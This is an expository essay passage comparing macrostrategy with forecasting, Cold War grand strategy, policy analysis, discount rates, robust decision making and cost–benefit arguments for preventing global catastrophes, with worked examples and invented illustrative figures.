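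Researchers can measure the effects of modest policies with randomised trials and compare the results with forecasts. For *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis collected 9,295 forecasts from 863 academic experts about seven large experiments on subjects such as psychotherapy and vaccination. Only 65 per cent of individual experts picked the better of two policies, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. It is unclear whether superforecasters do better. One researcher reported on Manifund, a funding site, that experienced forecasters predicted the effects of policies better than academics did. But in a survey discussed in the paper on returns to science, the two groups' best guesses about how development programmes would turn out two to nine years later were about equally accurate.

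Some of these trials bear on larger risks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, 30 superforecasters and 47 experts in biosecurity or virology predicted how much better novices would do at molecular biology lab work with access to AI chatbots. They also recorded in advance how different results would change their estimates of biological risk. The trial can test their predictions about the novices, but not their conclusions about the risk.

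AI may make conditional questions less work to forecast. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but that about a year earlier it did significantly worse on conditional ones. The experts he spoke to thought it was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions. However, an AI system could work through a thousand combinations of circumstances and compare cases that differ only in the action, while no human team would have the patience. In the laboratory example, it would forecast the risk separately for dangerous and safe laboratories, and find that the law helps in both. This works only if the system includes every circumstance that affects both the decision and the outcome.

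To test such forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilisations over thousands of years. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, so they can compare what happens with and without the change. This lets them check whether AI systems distinguish an action's effects from its correlates, at least in a world with rules written by people.

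## Grand strategy in war and foreign policy

Grand strategy concerns how a state should use all its resources, in peace as well as war, to secure its largest aims. Grand strategists plan against rivals who watch what they do and adjust, unlike viruses, which are unaffected by a forecast of next year's epidemics. They have to judge which actions will help, which will backfire and which should come first, so grand strategy seems closer to macrostrategy than forecasting is.

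### From winning wars to keeping the peace

The British military writer Basil Liddell Hart gave the best-known early definition of grand strategy in 1929. In his definition, military strategists try to win the war, while grand strategists direct all the nation's resources towards the war's political object and plan for the peace that follows. For example, a general might bomb an enemy's ports to shorten the fighting, but a grand strategist would also ask whether the damage would leave the enemy too bitter to keep the peace. Milevski (2012), in *The Mythology of Grand Strategy*, quotes the definition but disputes the common belief that Liddell Hart invented the idea. Writers were using the term by 1834, and J.F.C. Fuller, an older theorist whom Liddell Hart admired, wrote in 1923 that the grand strategist does his real work in peacetime.

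Later writers broadened the subject. Nichols and Preston (2020) collect many of the definitions in their introduction to *Rethinking American Grand Strategy*. For the historian Paul Kennedy, the crux is policy, in which leaders must combine military and non-military means to serve the nation's long-term interests. John Lewis Gaddis, who founded Yale's grand strategy programme with Kennedy, defines the subject as fitting aspirations that may be unlimited to capabilities that are always limited. *Does Grand Strategy Matter?* (2018) criticises this definition as far too broad, and it would indeed cover an individual's career plan. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *On Strategy, Grand and Mundane* (2016) raises a different concern, that no government can coordinate a whole nation's resources and that trying might militarise domestic policy.

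In *A Grand Strategy of Restraint*, the political scientist Barry Posen (2008) defines a grand strategy narrowly, as "a nation-state's theory about how to produce security for itself". Such a theory ranks threats and remedies, and explains why each remedy should work. Posen excludes pandemics and environmental change unless someone can show a connection with military power. Nichols and Preston would include them. They treat President George W. Bush's programme against AIDS in Africa as grand strategy because it served stability and America's reputation abroad.

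Stephen Walt, another political scientist, describes strategy as a set of "contingent predictions" that if we do A, B and C, then X, Y and Z should follow. These are the conditional predictions that Bostrom wants, and grand strategists were asking for them before FHI existed.

### A plan, a principle or a pattern

Nina Silove's *Beyond the buzzword* (2018) finds that scholars use "grand strategy" for three things. A grand plan is a detailed, usually written statement of a state's long-term ends and the means to reach them. A grand principle is an overarching idea that guides leaders' decisions. Grand behaviour is a lasting pattern in what a state does, whether or not anyone intended it. Roland's review of the article, *Article Review 93* (2018), gives the containment of the Soviet Union as an example of a grand principle, which the written plan *NSC 68* put into operation.

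Macrostrategy most resembles a grand principle. Many people who never meet could follow Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of an OK outcome, as many officials followed containment. It is less like a grand plan, because a plan needs someone to carry it out and humanity has no government to do so. Humanity arguably has a grand behaviour, which is to develop most technologies about as soon as it can. Nobody chose this pattern, and much of macrostrategy is about whether people should change it.

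### Containment after 1946

In February 1946 George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, sent Washington the Long Telegram, an account of what drove Soviet policy. In extracts reprinted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, he wrote that Soviet power does not follow fixed plans and usually withdraws when it meets strong resistance. He concluded that the United States could deal with the problem without a general war. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2004), the telegram influenced senior officials, but American policy still drifted for the rest of that year. In a 1947 article published under the name "X", quoted in Dickinson College's *Long Telegram (February 22, 1946)*, Kennan called for a "long-term, patient but firm" policy of containment.

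The National Security Council, which advises the president, set out the ends of containment in 1948, which were to reduce Soviet power until it no longer threatened the peace and to get the Soviet government to change how it behaved abroad. *NSC 68* repeated these aims for the council in 1950 and warned against permanently damaging the American economy and institutions in pursuing them. The official aims stopped short of the internal collapse of the Soviet Union, and Kennan's article allowed for a gradual mellowing of Soviet power as well as collapse, so Milevski simplifies the record in arguing that collapse was always containment's one specific end. The means included the Marshall Plan of aid to Western Europe, the NATO alliance and American military strength.

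What connected the means to the ends was a theory of how the rival would respond. Suppose the United States sends troops to a threatened border. Whether this helps depends on what drives the leaders in Moscow:

| Soviet leaders' main motive | Likely response | Effect of sending troops |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunism | They pull back | Helps |
| Fear of attack | They arm in reply | Harms |
| A fixed plan of conquest | They fight anyway | Helps only if the troops improve the chance of winning |

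Kennan's telegram put the Soviet Union in the first row and Hitler's Germany in the third. The political scientist Robert Jervis later made the contrast between the first two rows famous, calling them the deterrence model and the spiral model. Whether a military build-up helped or did harm depended on which model was right.

Officials also disagreed about which places mattered most. Kennan counted five regions with enough industry to wage a modern war: the United States, Britain, the Rhine valley with its neighbouring industrial areas, the Soviet Union and Japan. Only the Soviet Union was in hostile hands, and he thought the main task was to keep the other four from falling under hostile control. Most other places mattered much less to him. If the United States had 12 divisions to station abroad, by this reasoning it would put four each in Britain, the Rhine region and Japan, the three exposed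 regions.

In 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb and communists won the civil war in China. The following January President Truman ordered the review of strategy that produced *NSC 68*. According to Teaching American History's introduction to the document, its main author was Paul Nitze, who had replaced Kennan as the State Department's head of policy planning. The National Security Council compared continuing current policies, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of political, economic and military strength, and chose the build-up. Kennan's ranking of places mattered much less after that, because the Council now held that "a defeat of free institutions anywhere is a defeat everywhere".

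On that view, the 12 divisions might have to cover 12 countries with one division each, and the Soviet Union could attack any of them with more than one. Nitze proposed paying for more divisions. Truman had first asked for about $13.5 billion for defence in the 1951 financial year. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, Congress approved more than three times that amount.

The Korean War gave both men some support. South Korea lay outside Kennan's vital regions, and Stalin approved the invasion partly because he doubted that the Americans would fight for it, so leaving it off the list had invited an attack. Vietnam counts more heavily against Nitze. About 58,000 Americans died trying to prevent a defeat there. When South Vietnam fell in 1975, Laos and Cambodia also came under communist rule, but Japan and Western Europe remained secure American allies, so a defeat in one place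 had not been a defeat everywhere. Neither case shows that containment caused the Soviet collapse in 1991, which also had causes inside the Soviet Union.

Kennan and Nitze had the same goal and faced the same rival, but they disagreed about what to defend first and whether some kinds of strength would make the United States safer. For example, Kennan opposed a rush to build the hydrogen bomb, and Nitze supported it. Strategists continued to argue after the Cold War about whether particular uses of power make a country more or less safe. Posen argues that states balance against a power that looks too greedy, and that allies do less to defend themselves when another country will defend them. He therefore thinks the United States would be safer if it used its forces less.

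Governments often avoid saying which goals matter most. *Best Practices in Grand Strategy Design* (2025) criticises official strategies for listing threats without ranking them and policies without explaining how to carry them out. Roland suspects that American administrations are unwilling to rank their goals in public. But critics fault these documents because they expect a grand strategy to set priorities.

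### When a rival's reaction reverses a good move

Edward Luttwak argues in *Strategy: The Logic of War and Peace* (1987) that ordinary good sense can fail against an opponent who reacts. In his simplest example, an army must choose between a wide, direct road and a narrow, rough one. A traveller would take the good road, but an army may do better on the bad one because the enemy expects it on the good road and waits there.

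Invented numbers show how far this can go. The table gives the attacker's chance of success.

| | Defender guards the good road | Defender guards the bad road |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker takes the good road** | 20% | 90% |
| **Attacker takes the bad road** | 70% | 10% |

If the defender guards the good road, the attacker should take the bad one. But a defender who expects this will guard the bad road, and then the attacker should take the good one. These reversals resemble a deliberation ladder, but they come from each side thinking one step further about the other, not from new facts. Against an equally clever defender, the attacker does best to choose at random, taking the good road 6 times in 13. This gives a 47 per cent chance of success whichever road the defender guards.

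Luttwak applies the same logic to success. An advancing army gets further from its supplies and alarms more of its neighbours, so beyond some point each victory leaves it weaker. The Korean War fits this well. In the autumn of 1950, American-led forces drove the North Koreans out of the South and then continued towards the Chinese border. China sent in hundreds of thousands of soldiers, and by January the Americans had lost Seoul again. Kennan had supported defending the South but advised against advancing into the North.

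The formula for a sign can include such reactions. The probability of an outcome *o* after an action *a* is

P(*o* | *a*) = Σ P(*r* | *a*) × P(*o* | *a* and *r*)

where the sum runs over every reaction *r*. The difficulty is that a rival chooses *r* deliberately, often to cancel whatever *a* achieved. This undermines Bostrom's shortcut of treating everything beyond the near term as a random walk, since a determined opponent will try to reverse any early gain.

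Bostrom does consider how others would react. The third rung of his nanotechnology ladder is about irresponsible developers who carry on when responsible ones stop, and his paper on openness is largely about how competitors would behave. But his list of tentative signs gives each quantity a single verdict, and some of those verdicts could change once other people respond, as the history of biological weapons suggests. The United States renounced these weapons in 1969, and an international treaty banned them in 1972. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. The ban may still have done more good than harm, since it discouraged other countries. But anyone who assumed that signatories would comply would have overestimated its benefit.

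Even a warning about a weapon can draw an enemy's interest to it. In a 1999 memo Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that his group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Macrostrategists publish much of their reasoning, including their views on which technologies are most dangerous, whereas a general staff can keep its plans secret.

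Luttwak's logic applies less to natural risks, because asteroids and volcanoes do not react to anyone's plans. It also applies less to competition over a dangerous technology, because the competitors usually want to survive too, so a rival has no reason to prefer the response that is worst for everybody. Macrostrategists can therefore be more confident about whether a measure will help or harm when it addresses natural risks or when competitors would welcome it than when it would give one side a military advantage.

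### A state's interests and humanity's

A grand strategist usually accepts the state's survival and interests as the goal. Posen defines security to include sovereignty, territory and relative power as well as safety, and he observes that states have often risked their people's safety to protect the other three. A macrostrategist asks whether that goal is worth pursuing, and counts the people on the other side too. If one country gains security by making another less secure, the gain and the loss partly cancel out. The same issue arises when a government wants to develop advanced AI before a rival does.

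Grand strategists advise a particular government. Posen thinks a clear statement of strategy guides spending, helps large organisations work together, shows allies and adversaries what the state will fight for, and lets citizens judge the policy afterwards. Macrostrategists can guide a donor's spending in much the same way, but they often recommend things that no existing body could do, such as changing the order in which the world develops its technologies.

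Success means keeping the state secure without excessive sacrifice. People can see within their lifetimes whether a strategy has achieved this, although they may disagree about the cause. Errors also tend to show quickly. Nichols and Preston describe a meeting shortly before the 2003 invasion of Iraq at which Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, listed the war's aims. These included democratic institutions that would be a model for the region, a better life for Iraqis and international help with reconstruction. The military plan dealt mostly with defeating the Iraqi army. Nearly four years later, the United States had achieved only one of Feith's aims, keeping Iraq's territory intact. No macrostrategist has been able to compare aims with results so soon.

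### Ord's grand strategy for humanity

Toby Ord deliberately borrows the language of statecraft in *The Precipice* (2020), where he proposes a grand strategy for humanity. *What is existential security?*, a post on the EA Forum, quotes his account of it at length. The strategy has three phases:

1. Reach existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low".
2. Hold a Long Reflection, in which people take the time to work out what kind of future would be best.
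3. Achieve humanity's potential.

The first phase involves both dealing with immediate dangers and building institutions that will handle later ones. Ord does not think people need to foresee every future risk, as long as they become the sort of civilisation that takes new risks seriously. He explains with numbers why a low risk must also keep falling. At a constant 1 per cent per century, humanity would last 100 centuries on average. If the risk started at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of surviving every century would be

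(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 0.905

or about 90 per cent, however long the series continued. The post points out that a constant risk would also do if it were small enough. At one in 100 trillion per year, the total risk over a trillion years would be about 1 per cent.

Ord's phases put safety before expansion, even though the universe is expanding and whole galaxies move permanently out of reach every year. He argues that this loss doesn't justify "a grand strategy of haste", because the share lost each year is only about one part in five billion. A delay of 1,000 years would then lose one part in five million of what humanity could reach. If the value of the future is proportional to the resources within reach, lowering existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth about 50,000 times as much as avoiding that delay. Ord is applying the argument of Bostrom's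 astronomical waste paper to the choice of a grand strategy.

Ord's proposal has ends, a sequence and reasons for the sequence, but no strategist to direct it. He treats humanity as if it were a single agent making choices over its lifetime, and presents this as a useful way of thinking rather than a description of how people behave. The proposal could fit Silove's categories, since a principle can guide people whom nobody commands, though Roland notes that Silove does not ask whether anyone other than a state can have a grand strategy. Containment also had nobody in charge of it throughout, since it outlasted the presidents who began it, but each president commanded an army and proposed a budget. Ord's proposal would not qualify as grand strategy under Posen's definition, because it is not about a state producing its own security.

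The lack of a strategist matters most in the second phase, the Long Reflection, which requires everyone to put off irreversible decisions. Any group that settled other planets or redesigned its descendants in the meantime could decide the outcome before the others had finished thinking. The economist Robin Hanson has objected that only something like a powerful world government could prevent this, and that such a government would itself be dangerous. A grand strategist would want to know how to make restraint worthwhile for those who expect to gain by breaking it. Ord's phases describe what should happen in what order, but leave that problem largely unsolved.

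### Betts's doubts

People may be incapable of strategy even when they have a state to carry it out. Betts, in *Is Strategy an Illusion?* (2000), defines strategy as a plan for using military means to achieve political ends, and responds to ten criticisms of the idea that it can work. One is that people mistake luck for skill. Britain's decision to fight on in 1940 looks brilliant now, but Churchill relied partly on hopes that proved false, such as that bombing and revolts in occupied Europe would bring Germany down. Other criticisms are that war is too chaotic to predict, that enemies misread the signals meant to coerce them, that armies pursue their own goals instead of the government's, and that democratic leaders compromise until the plan no longer makes sense. Betts concludes that any particular strategy has weak prospects, but that leaders should not give up on strategy, because they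 could not justify the killing without some reason to think that force will achieve its purpose.

He later extended his doubts to grand strategy. *New writings on grand strategy* (Bennett, 2025) summarises his argument that elections, changes of leadership and domestic problems leave democratic governments little chance to follow a long-term plan. A recent example is Bush's AIDS programme, which ran for more than twenty years under presidents of both parties until a new administration disrupted it by freezing foreign aid in January 2025.

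The historian Hal Brands replies that leaders cannot avoid grand strategy, because all of them decide which goals and threats matter most and where to spend resources, even if only by instinct. According to Classics of Strategy, he thinks doing it well is extremely difficult but essential to attempt. Everyone may have to set priorities, but it doesn't follow that careful study makes them better at it. Betts had already pointed out that a thing can be necessary without being possible. Bostrom's reply to critics of prediction is similar to Brands's and has the same gap.

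There is little evidence to settle the matter. Lissner's *What Is Grand Strategy?* (2018) describes one line of research that looks for procedures that make a good grand strategy more likely. But Bennett complains that scholars often don't explain what makes a grand strategy effective, and *Disentangling Grand Strategy* (2018) finds that few of them derive testable claims from their theories, let alone test them. Bush's record on Iraq is discouraging for the search for better procedures. His officials planned the invasion badly and the 2007 troop "surge" carefully, but Nichols and Preston judge that the surge stabilised the war and still left nearly all the original aims out of reach.

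The doubt about luck applies even more strongly to macrostrategy. Historians of grand strategy can compare Rome, the Ottomans and the British Empire, and ask whether the same approach succeeded more than once. If humanity survives the coming centuries, that will be a single case, and people then will find it hard to tell whether good advice or luck was responsible. The doubt about democratic leaders also grows with the length of the plan, since Ord's first phase alone could outlast any present government. Betts's points about armies and coercion matter less to macrostrategists, who mostly advise donors and researchers. Their mistakes are less likely to start a war, but they also have fewer chances to learn from seeing a plan carried out.

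## Policy analysis and long-term planning under uncertainty

Most government decisions are much smaller than a grand strategy. Officials decide whether to build a flood wall, license a drug or tighten a limit on pollution, and policy analysts help them by comparing the options. Like grand strategists, analysts routinely work out which options would do harm and which of the rest should come first.

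### Eight steps and a flood

David Weimer and Aidan Vining, in their textbook *Policy Analysis*, define the activity as advice to a client about public decisions, informed by social values. Eugene Bardach, who taught public policy at Berkeley, breaks the work into eight steps in *A Practical Guide for Policy Analysis*:

1. Define the problem.
2. Assemble some evidence.
3. Construct the alternatives.
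4. Select the criteria.
5. Project the outcomes.
6. Confront the trade-offs.
7. Decide.
8. Tell your story.

Suppose the client is the mayor of a river town where floods do too much damage. The analyst collects flood records and property values, thinks of some alternatives, and takes total cost as the main criterion. The table shows the projected outcomes over 30 years, in millions of dollars. The figures are invented.

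| Option | Cost | Flood damage | Net benefit compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Flood wall, if nobody builds behind it | 90 | 60 | +50 |
| Flood wall, if developers build behind it | 90 | 140 | −30 |
| Buy and demolish the most exposed houses | 70 | 90 | +40 |
| Warning system | 5 | 180 | +15 |

The wall looks best only if the analyst ignores how people will respond to it. Land behind a wall seems safe, so developers build there, and a flood high enough to top the wall then does far more damage. Geographers call this the levee effect. An analyst who includes it finds that the wall does more harm than good, much as a crucial consideration reverses the case for a technology.

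The other two options both help. The warning system prevents $4 of damage for each dollar spent and the demolition about $1.60, so a mayor with little money should start with the warning system. A mayor who has $70 million but can fund only one project should choose the demolition. Some families would also lose their homes in the demolition, which the table doesn't show. Confronting the trade-offs means telling the mayor what she would be giving up.

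Bardach also warns against building a solution into the definition of the problem. An analyst who writes that there are too few shelters for homeless families has already assumed that shelters are the answer. Defining the problem as "too many families are homeless" allows the analyst to consider cheaper ways of keeping families in their houses. Policy analysts therefore sometimes question the goal they start with.

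### Cost–benefit analysis and discounting

The flood table is a small cost–benefit analysis. Analysts put a money value on each good and bad effect, convert future amounts into today's money, and add them up. The usual formula is

net present value = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

where Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year *t* and *r* is the annual discount rate. One reason for discounting is that money has other uses. If investments earn 2 per cent a year after inflation, $98 today can pay for $100 of damage next year. People also tend to prefer good things sooner.

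Over a year or two the choice of rate makes little difference, but over centuries it can decide the result. This is what $1 trillion of harm in 200 years is worth today:

| Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|
| 2% | $19 billion |
| 3% | $2.7 billion |
| 7% | $1.3 million |

At a discount rate of 7 per cent, it would not be worth spending $2 million now to prevent the harm. Even a rate of 2 per cent gives the distant future almost no weight, since $1 trillion of harm in 1,000 years would count for about $2,500 today.

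The discount rate can also determine whether an ordinary policy is worthwhile. The White House's *Valuing the Future* (2024) discusses the vaccine against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. Children have the vaccine at about 10, and the median age at diagnosis is 50, so most of the benefit comes some 40 years after the cost. If a course costs $300 and brings an average benefit of $1,000 after 40 years, that benefit is worth $453 today at a rate of 2 per cent, $307 at 3 per cent and $67 at 7 per cent. The vaccine is therefore clearly worth its cost at 2 per cent, barely worth it at 3 per cent and not worth it at 7 per cent.

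Some governments derive the rate from a formula associated with the economist Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here δ is pure time preference, which means caring less about something merely because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption is *g*, and η measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) gives the British figures as 1.5 per cent for δ, 1 for η and 2 per cent for *g*, which makes a discount rate of 3.5 per cent.

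Under the time-neutral view common at FHI, δ is zero but the rest of the formula still holds. The British rate would then fall to 2 per cent, and the trillion dollars of harm would have a present value of $19 billion instead of about $1 billion. A time-neutral economist can therefore still discount money, though not lives, because richer descendants will need it less. This reason does not apply to a catastrophe that leaves descendants poorer or leaves none.

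American guidance on discount rates has recently changed twice. Circular A-4 had guided federal agencies' analysis of regulations since 2003. Graham (2007), who ran the White House's regulatory review office when the circular came out, explains that agencies had to present results at both 7 and 3 per cent for effects within a generation. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both rates with a single rate of 2 per cent. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the default long-term rate fell gradually for more distant effects, reaching 1.1 per cent for those from 2164 to 2172.

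This lasted little more than a year. In a January 2025 executive order, the White House (2025) told its budget director to reinstate the 2003 circular, and *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* dates the reinstatement to February. In April the director also restored the 1992 guidance on federal programmes, which has a standard rate of 7 per cent (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). The Office of Management and Budget's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026) updated some other rates in March 2026, but these do not apply to regulation or to cost–benefit analysis of public investment. American regulators therefore again use discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent, and may add a lower rate as a further check when a rule affects later generations.

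Cordes, who reviewed the 2023 draft for the government, accepted the case for a discount rate below 7 per cent but thought the draft's 1.7 per cent was falsely precise. He suggested about 3 per cent, with 2 and perhaps 4 or 5 as alternatives. Across that range, the present value of the trillion dollars of harm runs from about $60 million to $19 billion. Even if economists settled most of their disagreements, the value of the distant future could still be uncertain by a factor of several hundred.

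### Bostrom's comparison with welfare economics

The social welfare function that Bostrom set beside maxipok in his 2014 talk might take this form:

W = (a × income) − (b × unemployment) + (c × equality) + (d × environment)

where the letters *a* to *d* are weights. Officials can estimate its terms, which makes it a usable stand-in for moral goodness, as Bostrom meant maxipok and his signposts to be over the very long run.

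Income counts as good in the economists' function, while Bostrom leaves open whether economic growth is good or bad. Over ten years, growth mostly means better food, housing and medicine. Over centuries, it may matter more that growth brings dangerous technologies sooner, or that it makes countries more willing to cooperate.

Bostrom had a similar doubt about sustainability, which usually means using resources no faster than nature replaces them. He compared humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can stand safely on the launch pad or travel safely through space, but one that burns just enough fuel to hover will eventually fall. On this view, humanity should try to sustain its trajectory rather than its present state. He added that he was not literally recommending burning more fossil fuel. The analogy assumes that humanity can't safely stay near its present level of technology, which is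 the claim behind maxipok and needs its own defence.

Policy economists are also less willing to combine everything into one total than the comparison suggests. In standard cost–benefit analysis, a dollar counts the same whoever receives it. Suppose a rule gives a poor household $80 and costs a rich one $100. Its costs exceed its benefits by $20, but if the analyst counts the poor household's dollars double, its benefits exceed its costs by $60. The 2023 draft encouraged agencies to consider weights of this kind. Cordes objected that a single weighted total would hide whether a rule was efficient. He wanted agencies to show separately who gains and who loses, and to leave the weighting to politicians.

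### Robust strategies across many futures

Cost–benefit analysts usually need a probability for each outcome. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND looked for a way to plan without agreed probabilities. They addressed what planners now call deep uncertainty, in which experts do not know or cannot agree how the world works, how likely its possible futures are, or how to value them. Scenario planners address the same problem with a handful of stories about the future, while Lempert and his colleagues used a computer to generate thousands of scenarios.

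Their method, which became known as robust decision making, starts with a list of what the planners can do, what they cannot control and how they will measure success. Analysts then use a computer model to work out what each strategy would lead to under many combinations of assumptions. They calculate each strategy's regret, which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best available strategy for that future. They look for the futures in which a promising strategy fails, change the strategy to deal with them, and run the model again.

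Imagine a government choosing how quickly to cut pollution, with invented scores for the results. Regret is in brackets.

| Strategy | Clean technology turns out cheap | Clean technology turns out expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Cut slowly | 60 (40) | 80 (0) |
| Cut quickly | 100 (0) | 40 (40) |
| Start quickly, ease off if costs are high | 90 (10) | 72 (8) |

The flexible strategy is not the best in any one scenario, but its regret is at most 10. It also has the highest expected value if the chance of cheap technology is between about 21 and 76 per cent. Two advisers who put that chance at 30 and 70 per cent should therefore choose the same strategy, despite their disagreement. An adviser who is sure that the technology will be cheap should still cut quickly.

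The RAND study of economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century found that fixed policies, whether cautious or ambitious, did badly in many of the futures. A strategy called "Safety Valve" did much better, performing reasonably well across a wide range of futures and by several standards of success. It set an early target for reducing pollution but relaxed the target if meeting it proved too expensive.

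Planners can compare interventions over a century without claiming to know what will happen, which brings policy analysis closer to macrostrategy. But they still need a model, and crucial considerations are often missing from it. For example, a simulation of growth and pollution that leaves out weapons can't show that a new weapon matters more than either, however many times planners run it.

Extinction causes a further difficulty. Suppose analysts model 10,000 futures, give extinction an enormous negative score, and find one future in which only a ban on some technology saves humanity. A planner who minimizes the maximum regret would have to support the ban, however unlikely that future is. If the planner instead counted the futures in which each strategy does acceptably well, that one future would hardly matter. But the count depends on which futures the analysts chose to model, so their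 choice works somewhat like a set of probabilities that nobody has defended.

### The vector field approach

Robust decision making handles disagreement about facts better than disagreement about values. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) tried to give advice that people with different values could all use. They assumed, without arguing for it, that AI far more capable than people would arrive this century, and asked how that should change what governments aim for.

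They did not choose an ethical standard. If someone now places emphasis *X* on a goal, such as economic equality, then under the special circumstances *Y* that superintelligent AI would bring, they should give it a new emphasis, f_Y(X). In the simplest case, *f* adds a fixed amount, so a government that gives equality a weight of 2 out of 10 would move to 4, and one that gives it 6 would move to 8. The two governments would still disagree, but both would give equality more weight than before. The name "vector field" comes from mathematics, where it means a field with an arrow at every point, like a weather map of wind directions.

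Bostrom and colleagues argue that in a very rich world, whether the powerful are generous at all matters more than how generous they are. Paying everybody in the world $40,000 a year would have cost several times the world's output in 2017. If output grew to between 50 and 75 times that level, 5 per cent of it would be enough. Someone who cares only slightly about poverty might oppose such a scheme today but support it then, because it would take such a small share of output.

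Another argument is that anyone who cares about fairness should want the benefits of superintelligent AI to reach everyone who shares the danger, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. The paper lists twelve aims under the headings of efficiency, allocation, population and process. They include better safety techniques, some benefit for everyone exposed to the risk, and protection for digital minds that can suffer.

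The approach works only if the same circumstances move many different people in the same direction. If every ideology needed its own answer, *f* would be just a "lookup table", as the paper acknowledges. Some people will not move at all. Someone who rejects redistribution on principle, rather than because of its cost, has no reason to accept it when it becomes cheap.

The paper also recommends directions for policy without specifying how much weight each should get. It favours both rapid progress and safety. It favours continuity, so that wealth and power do not become needlessly concentrated, but it also calls for somebody to be able to stabilise the world in an emergency, perhaps through intensive global surveillance or a single dominant authority. The paper gives little help to a government that has to choose between these aims. In the terms of Bostrom's earlier talk, it offers signs without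 priorities, though to people who do not share his ethics.

### Catastrophes in an ordinary cost–benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley use standard American methods of policy analysis to argue that governments should spend far more on preventing disasters, even if future generations do not matter at all.

In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Toby Ord has put the risk over the next century at 10 per cent from AI, 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent from full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the combined risk is about 17 per cent over the century, or 1.85 per cent per decade. An American alive today would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a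 catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

The proposed remedies include prototype vaccines, a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, taking nuclear missiles off high alert, and research on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley estimate that the package would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.

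They price those lives using the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average. The US Department of Transportation uses $7 million as its lowest value and $11.8 million as its main one.

| | Cautious assumptions | Assumptions they find more reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in risk over the decade | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
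| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit to Americans | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit per dollar spent | $1.60 | $20 |

The high discount rate does not rule out the proposal, because the deaths in question are at most ten years away. At 7 per cent, money loses about half its value over a decade and almost all of it over 200 years. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive.

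The weakest number is the estimated fall in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge set of worlds that match the evidence about ours, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in 1,000, which they call a low bar. But a cost–benefit analysis should use the net effect, and some of these measures could conceivably cause a catastrophe. For example, research on vaccines for dangerous viruses might lead to a leak. If the package prevented a catastrophe in one world in 1,000 and caused a catastrophe in one in 2,000, the cautious estimate of the benefit would halve to $323 billion, which is less than the cost. Shulman and Thornley note that experts disagree about the likely effects of the nuclear measures, yet they count the whole package as helpful. A macrostrategist would first want to examine whether each measure raises or lowers the risk.

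The result also depends on the size of the initial risk. If the chance of a catastrophe on this scale is only 3 per cent per century, and the package removes the same share of it, the benefit under the cautious assumptions falls to about $106 billion and the package fails. Under the more reasonable assumptions, the benefit is still about $1.3 trillion and the package passes easily. A low estimate of the risk therefore undermines the case for spending more only if the other assumptions are pessimistic too.

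Combining the measures makes it hard to see which of them are worth the money. Nearly 94 per cent of the estimated cost is for biological threats, although AI accounts for the largest share of the existential risk in Ord's figures. There is also a separate argument for the biological measures, which would cost about $30 billion a year. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the annual chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. This argument relies on a disaster that has already happened, and pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have occurred about once a century.

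Shulman and Thornley prefer cost–benefit analysis partly because they think the usual longtermist argument demands too much of governments. If losing all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, governments should accept almost any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in the risk. They might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. Voters would not accept this. Some moral views treat extinction as especially bad without demanding so much, but a government that adopted one would still have to decide how much to spend.

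According to the paper, a policy that passed the ordinary test would reduce existential risk almost as much as a strongly longtermist one, because it would already fund the best measures and further ones would achieve less. Suppose an engineered virus has a 10 per cent chance of spreading widely this decade, and a 10 per cent chance of ending civilisation if it does. The total risk is 1 per cent. Safer research could halve the first chance, which would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. Better detection could halve the second, but would remove only another 0.25 points after research has been made safer.

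"Almost as much" may not satisfy a longtermist. If 100 billion future lives depend on humanity's survival, a remaining risk of 0.01 percentage points means an expected loss of 10 million lives. Shulman and Thornley would close part of the gap by also counting what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each to protect the distant future, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a few survivors could start again. They argue that longtermists could try to persuade people to give more, but should not press governments to go beyond what citizens will support.

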